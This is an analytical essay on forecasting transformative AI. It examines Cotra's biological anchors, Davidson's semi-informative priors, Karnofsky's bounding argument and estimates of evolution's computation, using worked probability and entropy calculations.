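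A forecast's sensitivity to its inputs can be useful if it shows the forecaster which inputs to study. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and let readers vary them. But Hobbhahn pointed out that she used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices, which understated her uncertainty. Alexander thinks that if she had used ranges for these inputs, a formal analysis could have shown how much the forecast depended on them. It would probably also have produced a chance of transformative AI by 2031 higher than her 10%.

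A forecaster can also decline to give a number. One commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence* had to estimate in 2015 the size of the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than a thousand. He published that result, along with a flowchart of what might happen and how to respond.

### Fitting

The evidence that Cotra fitted her inputs to a date is much weaker, though Hobbhahn's post shows that she could have done so. Alongside his best guesses, he published a version with a median of about 2041, in which he had changed the weights on the anchors to allow for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out. He told readers to ignore those weights and look only at the final dates, so he was openly using the model to express a view that came from elsewhere. For his best guesses, by contrast, he collected his disagreements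 before seeing what dates they produced.

Fitting need not be deliberate. Karnofsky says that he and, to a lesser extent, Cotra tend to make their forecasts more conservative because they place the burden of proof on surprising claims. Cotra's longer halving time for algorithmic progress is consistent with that habit, although her stated reasons concern the task, not the date. Another commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence* argues that an institution can choose a sincere researcher whose conclusion won't shock it. That is possible, but the commenter offers no evidence that it happened.

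Cotra recalled in 2022 that the model's results were close to her overall view when she published, because no other way of thinking about the question had given her much reason to depart from them. The model could have shaped her view, or the reverse. Her early drafts could help settle this if they showed which inputs she changed after an unexpected result. Her inputs for spending and computing prices turned out to be nearly right, and someone who cared only about reaching 2050 would have had no reason to make them accurate.

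The Open Philanthropy character claims that the method would also have given about 2050 in earlier years, and offers this as evidence against fitting. But the method finds the date when steady trends reach a target, so a forecaster who starts from an earlier point on the same trends will get the same date, even if the target is wrong. Moravec's target of 10^13 operations per second would have pointed to the 2000s from almost any starting year, and human-level AI did not arrive then. Karnofsky himself writes that in 1990 people did not have enough information for such an estimate to make much sense.

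A harder test would use the formula to estimate the training computation needed for abilities machines already have, such as recognising speech, and compare the estimates with what developers used. Shor's bee comparison did something similar for the computation needed to run a model, but not to train one.

Cotra's dates have also been less stable since 2020. She moved her own median to 2040 by 2022, and Hobbhahn moved his to 2030 or earlier by the end of 2023.

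Karnofsky's best reply to the charge of fitting is that readers of the published model don't have to accept thirty years, since their medians ran from 15 years or less to his own 40. This answers the claim that the method always gives Platt's figure, but it also confirms that the method leaves a lot to the user's judgment. In another exchange under his post, a reader objected that suitable training data might run short before computation did. The reply was that Cotra's framework already allowed perhaps 5% for this, and that anyone who disagreed could open her spreadsheet and "make it 25% or whatever". Critics can use the spreadsheet to find a bad input, as Hobbhahn did with algorithmic progress, but they can't use it to determine the right value.

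### Whether anything could count against it

Cotra's forecast is partly falsifiable. She predicted how fast methods would improve, and within five years the data showed she was wrong by a wide margin. The compute targets are harder to test. If developers train a model with 10^31 FLOP and it is not transformative, a supporter can move probability from the short-horizon hypothesis to the medium-horizon one.

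Yudkowsky's alternative has a similar weakness. He expected a new paradigm to upset any forecast based on scaling up current methods, but nobody said in advance how large a change would count as one. Alexander thinks no such shift has happened and that reasoning models were too small a change to count. *Contra Alexander's half defence* counts them as exactly what Yudkowsky meant, because they gave developers a way to improve their systems without the usual increase in training.

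An early success would be more informative about Cotra's targets, but its implications would depend on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose developers build transformative AI in 2030 with 10^28 FLOP. Her targets assume 2020 methods, so a forecaster has to multiply that figure by the improvement in methods since 2020. At her rate, methods would have improved 16-fold and the 2020 equivalent would be about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is well below even her short-horizon figure and would count against her targets. At Epoch's rate, methods would have improved about 59,000-fold and the equivalent would be 6 × 10^32 FLOP, which is between her short and medium figures and would roughly confirm her targets.

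## Whether a range of twenty orders of magnitude beats ignorance

Cotra's unadjusted lifetime figure was 10^24 FLOP, and the evolution figure that Yudkowsky remembers from 2006 was about 10^43. Someone who believes only that AGI will need an amount between these two is uncertain by almost twenty orders of magnitude. Critics think a range that wide is hardly better than knowing nothing. Testing that claim requires choosing a probability distribution to represent knowing nothing, and there is more than one way to do so.

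### Choosing a scale

A forecaster with no relevant information can use an ignorance prior, a probability distribution that favours no possibility over another. This is easy for a die, because each of the six faces gets a probability of one sixth. An amount of computation has no obvious set of equally likely possibilities, so the forecaster has to decide which intervals to treat as equally likely, and the forecast depends heavily on that decision.

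A range from 10^24 to 10^44 FLOP spans twenty orders of magnitude. If every value in that range is equally likely, there is a 90% chance that AGI needs between 10^43 and 10^44 FLOP, because 90% of the range lies there. The chance that it needs less than 10^34 FLOP is one in ten billion. If each order of magnitude is equally likely instead, that chance is 50%.

Spreading probability evenly over years gives another answer. Suppose developers increase computation tenfold every year for ten years and then, as money runs short, tenfold every two and a half years. They would need 35 years to cross the range. A forecaster who treats those years as equally likely assigns a 29% probability to the first ten, by the end of which computation reaches 10^34 FLOP.

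People who argue about anchors usually spread probability evenly over orders of magnitude rather than over FLOP. This is sensible, because an even spread over FLOP would put the chance that 10^34 FLOP is enough at about one in ten billion, and hardly anyone in the debate thinks it is that low. But rejecting that figure is a judgment about AI, so a forecaster who relies on it already claims to know something about how much compute AI needs.

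### A median 50,000 years away

Yudkowsky shows in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* how a forecast can look humble while making a very confident claim. His character Humbali notices that Yudkowsky expects AGI earlier than Open Philanthropy does. An earlier median packs more probability into each year, which lowers the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Humbali concludes that, to the extent that Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should spread his probabilities out and move his median later.

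Yudkowsky replies with the example of a forecast whose median is 50,000 years from now. A forecaster could reach it by reasoning that humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI and will probably need about as long again. By Humbali's measure this forecast is extremely modest. But someone who gets that median by spreading belief evenly over the next 100,000 years is 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand, and Humbali has to admit that he would call that overconfident.

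He falls back on a distribution spread over the next century with a median about 30 years away, which he says is about as uncertain as anybody could be. He argues that a later median would amount to claiming that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and an earlier one that it probably will. The same argument works for a median of 10 years or 300, so it gives no reason to prefer 30.

One of Yudkowsky's readers answered the puzzle by saying that a person who finds a mistake in a calculation should go back towards the beliefs he held before the calculation, which need not be the most spread-out ones. Readers also noted that the most spread-out distribution depends on how one divides up the years.

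The median of 50,000 years also depends on the unit. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* suggested counting people who could ask the question, instead of years. If their number grows exponentially, about half of them live during the last doubling before AGI, so a typical one should expect AGI to be about one doubling away. For a group that grows by 10% a year, that is about seven years. Two forecasters who both claim to know nothing can therefore give medians of 50,000 years and seven years.

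### An even spread over twenty orders of magnitude

A forecaster who works in orders of magnitude can calculate how much each further belief adds. Spreading probability evenly from 10^24 to 10^44 FLOP gives each order of magnitude 5%. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, close to the rate that Alexander takes from Epoch AI, developers cross one order of magnitude a year, so AGI initially has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance for the next year rises with each year that passes without AGI. After ten such years, ten orders of magnitude remain, each with a 10% chance.

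Raising the ceiling to 10^64 FLOP doubles the number of orders of magnitude and halves the probability of each, to 2.5%. This loses one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Here the question is whether AGI needs less than 10^44 FLOP.

Now suppose the forecaster keeps the lower ceiling and has a favourite region, six orders of magnitude wide, that gets half the belief. Each of those six gets 8.3%, and each of the other fourteen gets 3.6%. The standard measure of how much this adds to the even spread is relative entropy:

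D = Σ p × log2(p ÷ q)

For each order of magnitude, p is its probability in the new forecast and q its probability in the old one. The logarithm converts their ratio into a number of doublings, which is negative if the probability fell. The formula then averages these doublings, giving most weight to the outcomes that the new forecast considers most likely. For the favoured region:

D = 0.5 × log2(8.33 ÷ 5) + 0.5 × log2(3.57 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.37 − 0.24 = 0.13 bits

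Lowering the ceiling from 10^64 to 10^44 adds about eight times as much information as favouring a region of six orders of magnitude below it. The forecaster would have to put about 87% of the probability in that region to gain one bit of information from favouring it.

The next table compares the three forecasts and shows how long developers take to reach the halfway point with growth of tenfold a year and with the slower growth of about 2.5-fold a year that Cotra's assumptions imply after 2025.

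| Forecast | Information gained over the widest spread | Years to a 50% chance, at tenfold growth | Years to a 50% chance, at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, 10^24 to 10^64 | None | 20 | 50 |
| Even spread, 10^24 to 10^44 | 1 bit | 10 | 25 |
| Same range, half the belief in the middle six orders of magnitude | 1.13 bits | 10 | 25 |

Favouring the middle of the range doesn't move the median, but changing the ceiling or the growth rate moves it by a factor of two or more.

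Relative entropy can understate how much a belief matters, because it ignores where on the scale the favoured region lies. If the six favoured orders of magnitude are the lowest ones, the chance of AGI within six years of tenfold annual growth in compute rises from 30% to 50%. A government would want to know that, even though the information gain is still only 0.13 bits. Biological detail in the middle of the range is therefore most useful if it shifts belief towards one end rather than confirming the middle.

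### Whether 10^60 would have changed anything

In the forum debate over Karnofsky's reply, one critic thought the defence would not have changed meaningfully if the evolution figure had come out at 10^60 instead of 10^43. If so, the defence did not depend on the figure, however careful the calculation was.

A defender replied that if probability is spread evenly across the range, raising the upper limit so that the range covers about forty orders of magnitude instead of twenty cuts the probability of each order of magnitude from about 5% to about 2.5%, which he considered a large change. A much higher limit would also make it easier to believe that the estimates based on neural networks are too low.

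He defended the even spread as a general rule of thumb. If a task is possible with 10^43 FLOP but not with 10^23, and one knows nothing else, there is about a 50% chance that 10^33 is enough. The critic was surprised that anyone would accept this as a rule about algorithms. For example, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 10^20 one at a time takes about 10^20 additions, but a schoolbook formula gives the answer in three operations, far below the middle of that range. The defender replied that other evidence can always override a first guess. He also said that for astronomically large ranges he would no longer treat orders of magnitude as equal steps and would guess a much lower midpoint, so his rule depends on a choice of scale too.

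The critic's more specific complaint was that the limit was calculated for the wrong method. An upper limit on the computation needed to imitate evolution is weak evidence about neural networks, whose improvement might level off long before AGI however large they become. Four more orders of magnitude of computation would not give simulated evolution a 20% chance of success, because 10^27 FLOP is far too little for it. If they do produce AGI, it will be through some other method, for which the limit was not calculated. The defender meant the limit to apply to the best method anyone finds, which can't need more computation than a method that is known to work. He agreed that nobody should forecast from this consideration alone, but thought 20% for the next four orders of magnitude was still better than most communities' estimates.

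The critic is nearly right about Cotra's published date. Her evolution anchor had a weight of 10% and a median of about 2090. If its estimate had been 10^60 FLOP, the anchor would have added almost nothing to her probabilities for this century. Her probability for 2052 would have fallen by less than five percentage points, and her probability for 2100, which was almost 80%, would have fallen by between five and ten.

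A cruder forecast shows how much Cotra's other anchors added. It spreads 90% of the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude between her lifetime and evolution figures, 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, and keeps her other 10% for the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low. The median requirement is then about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. If training compute starts from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches that amount in about 2046, compared with Cotra's median of 2052. Her estimates of horizon lengths, parameter counts and the genome moved the date by about six years, while using tenfold annual growth in the crude forecast would move it by sixteen.

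This supports the critics' view that the endpoints and the growth rate mostly determine the forecast. Biology still contributes, because the upper endpoint is a biological figure. But a forecaster in 2020 could have set the lower endpoint near 10^24 FLOP without knowing anything about brains, because GPT-3 was not AGI.

One commenter on Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* made a broader complaint, that Cotra's report needed many assumptions to reach conclusions that weren't very strong. He called it the opposite of compression. He had already changed his mind after seeing GPT-3 and didn't change it again after reading the report. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued instead that if the compute requirement depends on both the brain's computation and the relative efficiency of machines, learning about the brain removes some uncertainty even if the efficiency remains unknown.

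### A forecast from the record of failure

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) models ignorance more carefully, to give Open Philanthropy a forecast to compare with ones like Cotra's. Davidson imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, the year researchers usually treat as the start of the field. Once a year this person learns how much time, labour and computation has gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks how likely this person should think AGI is in the coming decades. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* contrasts this with Cotra's approach, which relies on assumptions about how AI works internally and which developments matter most.

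He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and spread belief evenly over every possible value of that chance from 0 to 1. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1 ÷ (n + 2). By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1 in 66. The chance of sixteen more failures is:

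65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

This leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule gives the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance of succeeding within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial. The chance of success within ten years is 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials. Like an even spread over FLOP, Laplace's even spread requires the forecaster to choose the divisions.

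Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability. If this is 1/N, his preferred version of the formula gives the next trial a chance of 1 ÷ (N + n) after n failures. He chose N by considering similar cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and settled on a range of 100 to 1,000, with 300 as his central value. At that value, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. He concludes that the record of failure is weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. Someone who puts the chance by 2036 much below 5% must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

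He also counted trials in two other ways. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have worked on AI. In the other, it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. Both inputs were growing quickly, so many more trials would take place by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
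| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined these versions, giving each an initial weight of 30% and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

These priors are "semi-informative" because the first-trial probability draws on some knowledge about research projects. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* thought even that name too generous, because AI research has no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. Davidson accepts that the trials are not literally real, but argues that other frameworks would give similar results because the choice of inputs matters more than the framework. That makes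 the first-trial probability more important, and he chose it by judgment. Changing it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the calendar-year estimate for 2036 from 9% to 1.5%.

The estimate also depends on the start date and how trials are counted. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC. With N at 300 and one trial per calendar year, seven thousand years of failure lower the chance of success by 2036 to 0.2%. Technology improved much more slowly in ancient times, so Davidson tried weighting each year by an estimate of its technological progress. The thousands of years before 1956 then count as only 139 trials, and the chance rises to 3%.

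### What the biological figures add

Most of Davidson's work uses no biology, but one part of his computation version does, and he admits that it departs from the spirit of the report. He tried two biological figures for the amount of compute at which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. The lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, and the evolution figure of 10^41 FLOP gave 17%. Without either, the computation version gave about 10%.

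The evolution figure is seventeen orders of magnitude higher than the lifetime figure, yet it makes AGI more likely by 2036 because Davidson started counting failures later for it. This later start affected the probability more than the difference in compute did. He counted failures from 1956 for the lifetime figure, but for the evolution figure he started at 10^21 FLOP, about two weeks of a brain's computation, because developers would need to run an AGI for at least that long to find its bugs. The largest training runs in 2020 were only about 300 times larger than that, so there were few failures to count.

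Cotra's forecast differs from Davidson's much more for 2100 than for 2036. She gave roughly 15% for 2036, compared with his 8%, and almost 80% for 2100, as Astral Codex Ten reports, compared with his 20%. Measured by relative entropy, the difference is about 0.04 bits for 2036 and 1.2 bits for 2100. Davidson's forecast is for programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as cheaply as a person, while Cotra's is for transformative AI, but that distinction can hardly explain so large a gap.

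Part of the difference comes from spending. Davidson assumed that spending on the largest training run would stay at $1 billion after 2036, while Cotra's projection reached about $180 billion by 2040. The rest comes largely from the ceiling. Davidson's method deliberately sets no point by which AGI will probably have arrived, so each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next trial will succeed. A ceiling has the opposite effect, because each failure narrows the range in which AGI could still arrive. Suppose nobody has built AGI with 10^24 FLOP. Spreading probability evenly across the orders of magnitude from there to 10^44 gives a 50% chance of success by 10^34. Davidson's formula with the evolution figure gives 30%, because it leaves half of the initial probability above 10^41, with no upper limit.

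Karnofsky recommends the anchors for this kind of disagreement, as a tool for changing one's mind when starting from conventional wisdom "and perhaps semi-informative priors". By conventional wisdom he means the common feeling that AI is nowhere close. Davidson's calendar-year version of the priors is one such starting point. With N at 300, its median in 2020 was about 360 years away. Someone who holds that view and then accepts an upper endpoint near 10^41 FLOP has a strong reason to expect AI sooner, because Cotra projects that this much computation will become affordable this century. The argument depends on evolution's total being a real ceiling and on computation continuing to get cheaper.

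One of Yudkowsky's readers saw the same use for the biological figures. He thought many well-read people treat them as the minimum compute AGI could need, and so expect AGI after 2100. Showing these people that the figures may be closer to the maximum could lead them to expect AGI sooner, even if better-informed people learn almost nothing from the figures.

Karnofsky doesn't think the anchors should sway someone who expects AGI soon for unrelated reasons. Against such a person, he would mostly argue that there is a lack of strong arguments for an early date. He moved his own forecast later after reading Cotra's report, which convinced him that some biological arguments for early AI were weaker than he had thought.

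## The reply that anchors give bounds, not dates

Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's model, but he still relies on it heavily to judge by what year it would be surprising if nobody had developed transformative AI. He thinks most of Yudkowsky's essay attacks a different use of the model, treating its median as the most likely date.

Karnofsky compares Cotra's model with a climate model, which tries to include every major factor that affects temperature to produce a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out known factors that will almost certainly matter, so Karnofsky combines the model's compute figures with informal reasoning about those factors.

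### Karnofsky's probabilities

The table gives his 2021 probabilities and the range outside which he would have trouble understanding someone's view.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with | Cotra's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Roughly 15% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% | 50% by 2052 |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% | Almost 80% |

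Karnofsky would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. By then, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt even once. They would also have had forty years to improve their methods and collect training data. He usually takes mild surprise to mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered his estimate for transformative AI by 2060 to about 50% because he thinks surprising claims bear a burden of proof.

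In the model, developers will be able to afford as many computations by 2100 as all animals in history have performed. Eighty years is also longer than programmable digital computers have existed. Karnofsky says he would be "significantly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2100, and he gives it a two-in-three chance of arriving by then.

These bounds are very soft. He puts half of his probability beyond 2060 and a third beyond 2100. Few people would be surprised by an outcome they had given a 50% chance, so after the reduction his statement about 2060 is hard to distinguish from an ordinary median. The reduction comes from his view of the burden of proof, not from Cotra's model.

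His limits for 2036 have a different basis. He wouldn't go below 10%, because the model includes plausible scenarios in which enough computation is affordable by then, and because profitable AI products could attract investment that speeds up progress. He wouldn't go above 50%, because every argument he had heard for such an early date depended on several uncertain things going right. Fifteen years might not be enough to assemble the training data, for example, and he saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm in that time.

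That upper limit now looks like Karnofsky's weakest judgment. According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2026 most forecasts of AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A median before 2036 is outside the range he found reasonable. The limit also never followed from the bounding argument, because showing that some amount of computation is enough doesn't show that a smaller amount would be insufficient.

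### The weaknesses he admits

Cotra's model treats transformative AI as the product of one gigantic training run, in which a network learns the hardest human tasks by trial and error. Karnofsky thinks it almost certainly won't happen that way. He expects useful but narrow systems to attract money and attention and generate data about how people work with them. Developers would use these to build broader systems, until some combination of systems could automate enough scientific research to transform the world.

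The model also treats computation as the only serious obstacle. Developers need researchers and experiments too, and a way to give an AI a huge number of attempts at a task such as running a research project. Karnofsky accepts that this could prove prohibitively difficult, and that a breakthrough, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could make the giant training runs unnecessary. Transformative AI could therefore come much later or much earlier than the model implies, for reasons it doesn't include.

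### The argument as premises

A model of a method that nobody will use can still support a bound. Cotra's report, which Karnofsky quotes in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, argues that once one route is affordable, somebody may well develop transformative AI "through that route or any cheaper route". The argument has three premises:

1. Some method would produce transformative AI with a certain amount of computation.
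2. Developers will be able to afford that much computation by a certain year.
3. By that year, they will have used that method or a cheaper one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first premise has an 85% chance of being true, and that each of the others has an 85% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all three are true is then about 61%, close to what Karnofsky normally means by mild surprise. The chance of transformative AI by that year would be somewhat higher, because developers might succeed another way even if the first or second premise is false.

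Yudkowsky denies the first premise. He suspects that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving long before it reached human intelligence. Karnofsky doesn't think that exact design would work either, but he considers something fairly close to it a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation. He writes that, with slight changes, the assumption Yudkowsky calls "tentative" and probably false seems probably true to him, though still tentative. He also rightly notes that most of Yudkowsky's essay is about other things.

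Yudkowsky accepts the third premise and uses it against Cotra. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he compares AI researchers to shoppers who choose whatever is cheapest and arrives soonest, so he expects them to find a better route to AGI before they can afford hers.

Nostalgebraist complained that the model depends on computing continuing to get cheaper, a complaint that applies to the second premise. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth first. The comparison understates the risk to the model, since an end to cheaper computing is far more likely than a meteor strike. Such an end would also weaken the bound for 2100 the most, because that bound requires the longest run of improvement.

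The second premise has become stronger for earlier dates since 2021. Cotra's long-horizon figure for a brain-sized network is 10^38 FLOP, fifteen orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Her assumptions imply that effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year after 2025, so developers would reach that figure in about 2058, which fits Karnofsky's choice of 2060. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate Alexander takes from Epoch AI, they would reach it in about 2035. Growth that fast may not last, and Karnofsky's argument also relied on having forty years to solve other problems. But someone who accepts his reasoning and the newer growth rate should begin to be surprised well before 2060.

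The reader who warned Karnofsky that training data might run short was in effect doubting the third premise. GPT-3 could learn from vast amounts of existing text, but nobody knows what data would teach a system the abilities that transformative AI needs. Another reader answered that a company can pay people to produce data. A company spending $10 billion on a training run could hire 2,000 professionals for five years at $100,000 a year each, for a tenth of the cost of the run. The first reader replied that this works for translations or labelled videos, where people know what to produce, but that making data for much harder tasks is itself a research problem.

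Cotra expected her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, such as by 2025, because data, safety testing or regulation could delay developers even after they could afford the computation. She expected it to underestimate the chance for dates such as 2075, because by then somebody would probably have found an entirely different way to build it.

### Too high but not an upper bound

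Near the end of Yudkowsky's dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character accuses him of holding conflicting positions. Yudkowsky claims that 2050 is predictably too late, because researchers will find methods that need less compute before then. He also denies that the calculation gives even a soft upper bound, because the method it describes might not work.

The character says Yudkowsky must choose between two positions. If the method would work with roughly the estimated amount of computation, 2050 is a soft upper bound, and better methods will probably bring AGI sooner. If ignorance about how to build AI could push the requirement well above the estimate, 2050 is not a bound, but it isn't predictably too late either. Yudkowsky interrupts to point out that the proposal already requires ten trillion times as much computation as the single brain that earlier forecasters used as their anchor.

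He then admits that "there's some justice to that" and separates his two claims. He now says the biological estimate gives very little information about when AGI will arrive. Separately, his own view of AI leads him to expect AGI sooner than Open Philanthropy does.

Yudkowsky conceded more than he needed to, because an estimate can be too high without being a reliable bound. Suppose there is a 60% chance that researchers find a cheaper method and build AGI before 2050. If they don't, suppose there is a 25% chance that the brain-sized network works by then. The total is:

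60% + (40% × 25%) = 70%

A forecaster with these beliefs should put the median date for AGI before 2050, but should still see a 30% chance that it arrives later than 2050. The anchor contributes only 10 of the 70 percentage points for arrival by 2050, and the other 60 come from methods that don't depend on it.

Karnofsky would give the network a better chance. Raising the 25% to 75% brings the total to 90%, and 2050 becomes a reasonable soft upper bound. Whether the estimate is a bound therefore depends mostly on the first premise, which neither side argues at length.

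As Alexander describes it, Yudkowsky's own case for an early date is that AGI will arrive before the 2050s either because deep learning succeeds quickly or, failing that, because researchers find a new paradigm. This closely resembles Cotra's "that route or any cheaper route", but Yudkowsky reaches an earlier date because he has more confidence in the unknown routes.

### The evolution anchor as a ceiling

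The first premise looks safest when the method is evolution, which has produced human intelligence at least once. Karnofsky thinks it reasonable to reject the figure of 10^43 operations that Yudkowsky recalled as a median, but he finds it hard to see how the number could be irrelevant. He argues that people can surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

Adam Shimi, defending Yudkowsky, accepted that the resources needed to simulate evolution in enough detail would be an upper bound, but he thought the number was too large, and the necessary detail too uncertain, to have any bearing on when AI will arrive. Karnofsky replied that in Cotra's report the evolution anchor alone implies roughly a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. That would matter a great deal to someone who had expected none, provided that 10^41 FLOP is enough.

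The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that Cotra's evolution anchor might not be an upper bound. Cotra counted the computation in animals' nervous systems, but neurons respond to what an animal sees, touches and eats. Anyone who reran evolution on a computer would have to simulate those surroundings too, just as AlphaGo's developers had to simulate the Go board. Sempere didn't know how detailed the simulated world would need to be. He estimated that a world as simple as the video game Minecraft would take only about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, while one with a realistic atmosphere might be far beyond any existing supercomputer.

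A commenter tried to work out whether simulating the environment would change the total. Cotra's figure allows 10^25 FLOP for each second of evolution, so adding 4 × 10^24 for the environment would hardly affect the result. Divided among the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres, that is about 10^10 FLOP per square metre for each simulated second. A ten-metre square would get roughly what a fast graphics card can do in a second. Sempere objected that animals and objects would keep moving between squares, which makes it awkward to simulate each square separately.

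The total is much higher if every worm needs its own detailed environment. Giving each of Cotra's 10^21 worms a modest graphics card, at 10^11 FLOP per second, raises it to about 10^48 FLOP. The commenter didn't think the worms mattered that much. Cotra herself expected the environment to need less computation than the model, partly because programs that play video games already use about as much computation as the games.

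Shulman and Bostrom considered an early form of this objection in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They noted that evolution took place in a physically realistic world without having to simulate it, and that simulating one down to its smallest particles would be infeasible. But they doubted that anybody would need to. An artificial environment that rewarded abstract reasoning would probably produce intelligence more efficiently than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast reflexes and resistance to parasites. They did not think engineers could avoid simulation by letting robots evolve in the real world, because important steps might then take millions of years.

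In their own estimate for the nervous systems, Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10^25 neurons over a billion years and calculated that repeating this in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, which comes to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP over the year. The lower end seems to be a slip, since even the simplest neuron models they mention would give 10^34 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^41 FLOP in total.

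Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out in 2023 to expand on Sempere's criticism but found it hard to make progress. Instead, they collected the published criticisms of the anchor and how far each would move Cotra's figure. They also made a separate estimate from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. An earlier version of that method converted energy into computation at Landauer's physical limit, but Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human brain or body, which lowered the result by four to six orders of magnitude.

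| Estimate of evolution's computation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, using the efficiency of the human body | 2 × 10^40 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, using the efficiency of the human brain | 6 × 10^40 |
| Cotra | 10^41 |
| Cotra's nervous systems, plus a graphics card for every tiny animal | 10^48 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neuron models | 3 × 10^51 |

Ahuja and Schmidt regard their lower figure as a conservative upper limit, because the average organism turns energy into computation less efficiently than a person does. Their figure is a useful check on Cotra's count of nervous systems, but it doesn't answer Sempere, because the energy in a river is a poor guide to how many operations a computer would need to simulate it.

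A total of 10^48 FLOP would weaken Karnofsky's case for 2100. At Cotra's rates of improvement, with spending at its ceiling, another seven orders of magnitude would take about thirty years, which moves the evolution anchor's median from about 2090 to about 2120. His case doesn't depend on that anchor alone, since in the model the largest neural-network runs become affordable decades earlier. The anchor could also be too high. Natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers who aimed for it might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude.

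### Whether evolution was lucky

Even if we knew exactly how much computation evolution used, that amount might not be enough to produce intelligence again. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who wonders how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, which arises when people could only have observed one of the possible outcomes.

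If intelligence evolves on one planet in a thousand, a programmer who reran Earth's history once would almost certainly fail. A thousand runs would give about a 63% chance of at least one success and take 10^44 FLOP instead of 10^41. If the odds are one in 10^1000, the ceiling is too high to be useful.

Philosophers disagree about what we can infer here from our own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss: God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists. Someone who knows only that he exists should then think heads and tails equally likely, since he would have existed either way. If he also accepts the Self-Indication Assumption, he favours hypotheses on which more people exist, and should think tails a hundred times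 likelier.

The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the evolution anchor, because a universe in which intelligence evolves easily contains far more people like us. But the support is so strong that almost no biological evidence could overturn it, which Shulman and Bostrom admit some readers will find objectionable. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that people evolved is no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere.

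Other animals provide some evidence about how much luck evolution needed to produce intelligence. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses and crows each developed memory and tool use separately from our ancestors. A selection effect guarantees that we find these abilities in our own line, but it doesn't guarantee that we find them in others. Evolution therefore probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals. This evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which all these animals inherited, or the later step from clever animals to human intelligence.

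Shulman and Bostrom's other evidence is about timing. They borrow an example from Hanson in which people have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Among the successes, every hard lock seems to have taken about the same time, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years, and about that much time is left at the end. People appeared more than four billion years into Earth's history, with probably about a billion habitable years left. This suggests that our evolution involved only a handful of very unlikely steps, with at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

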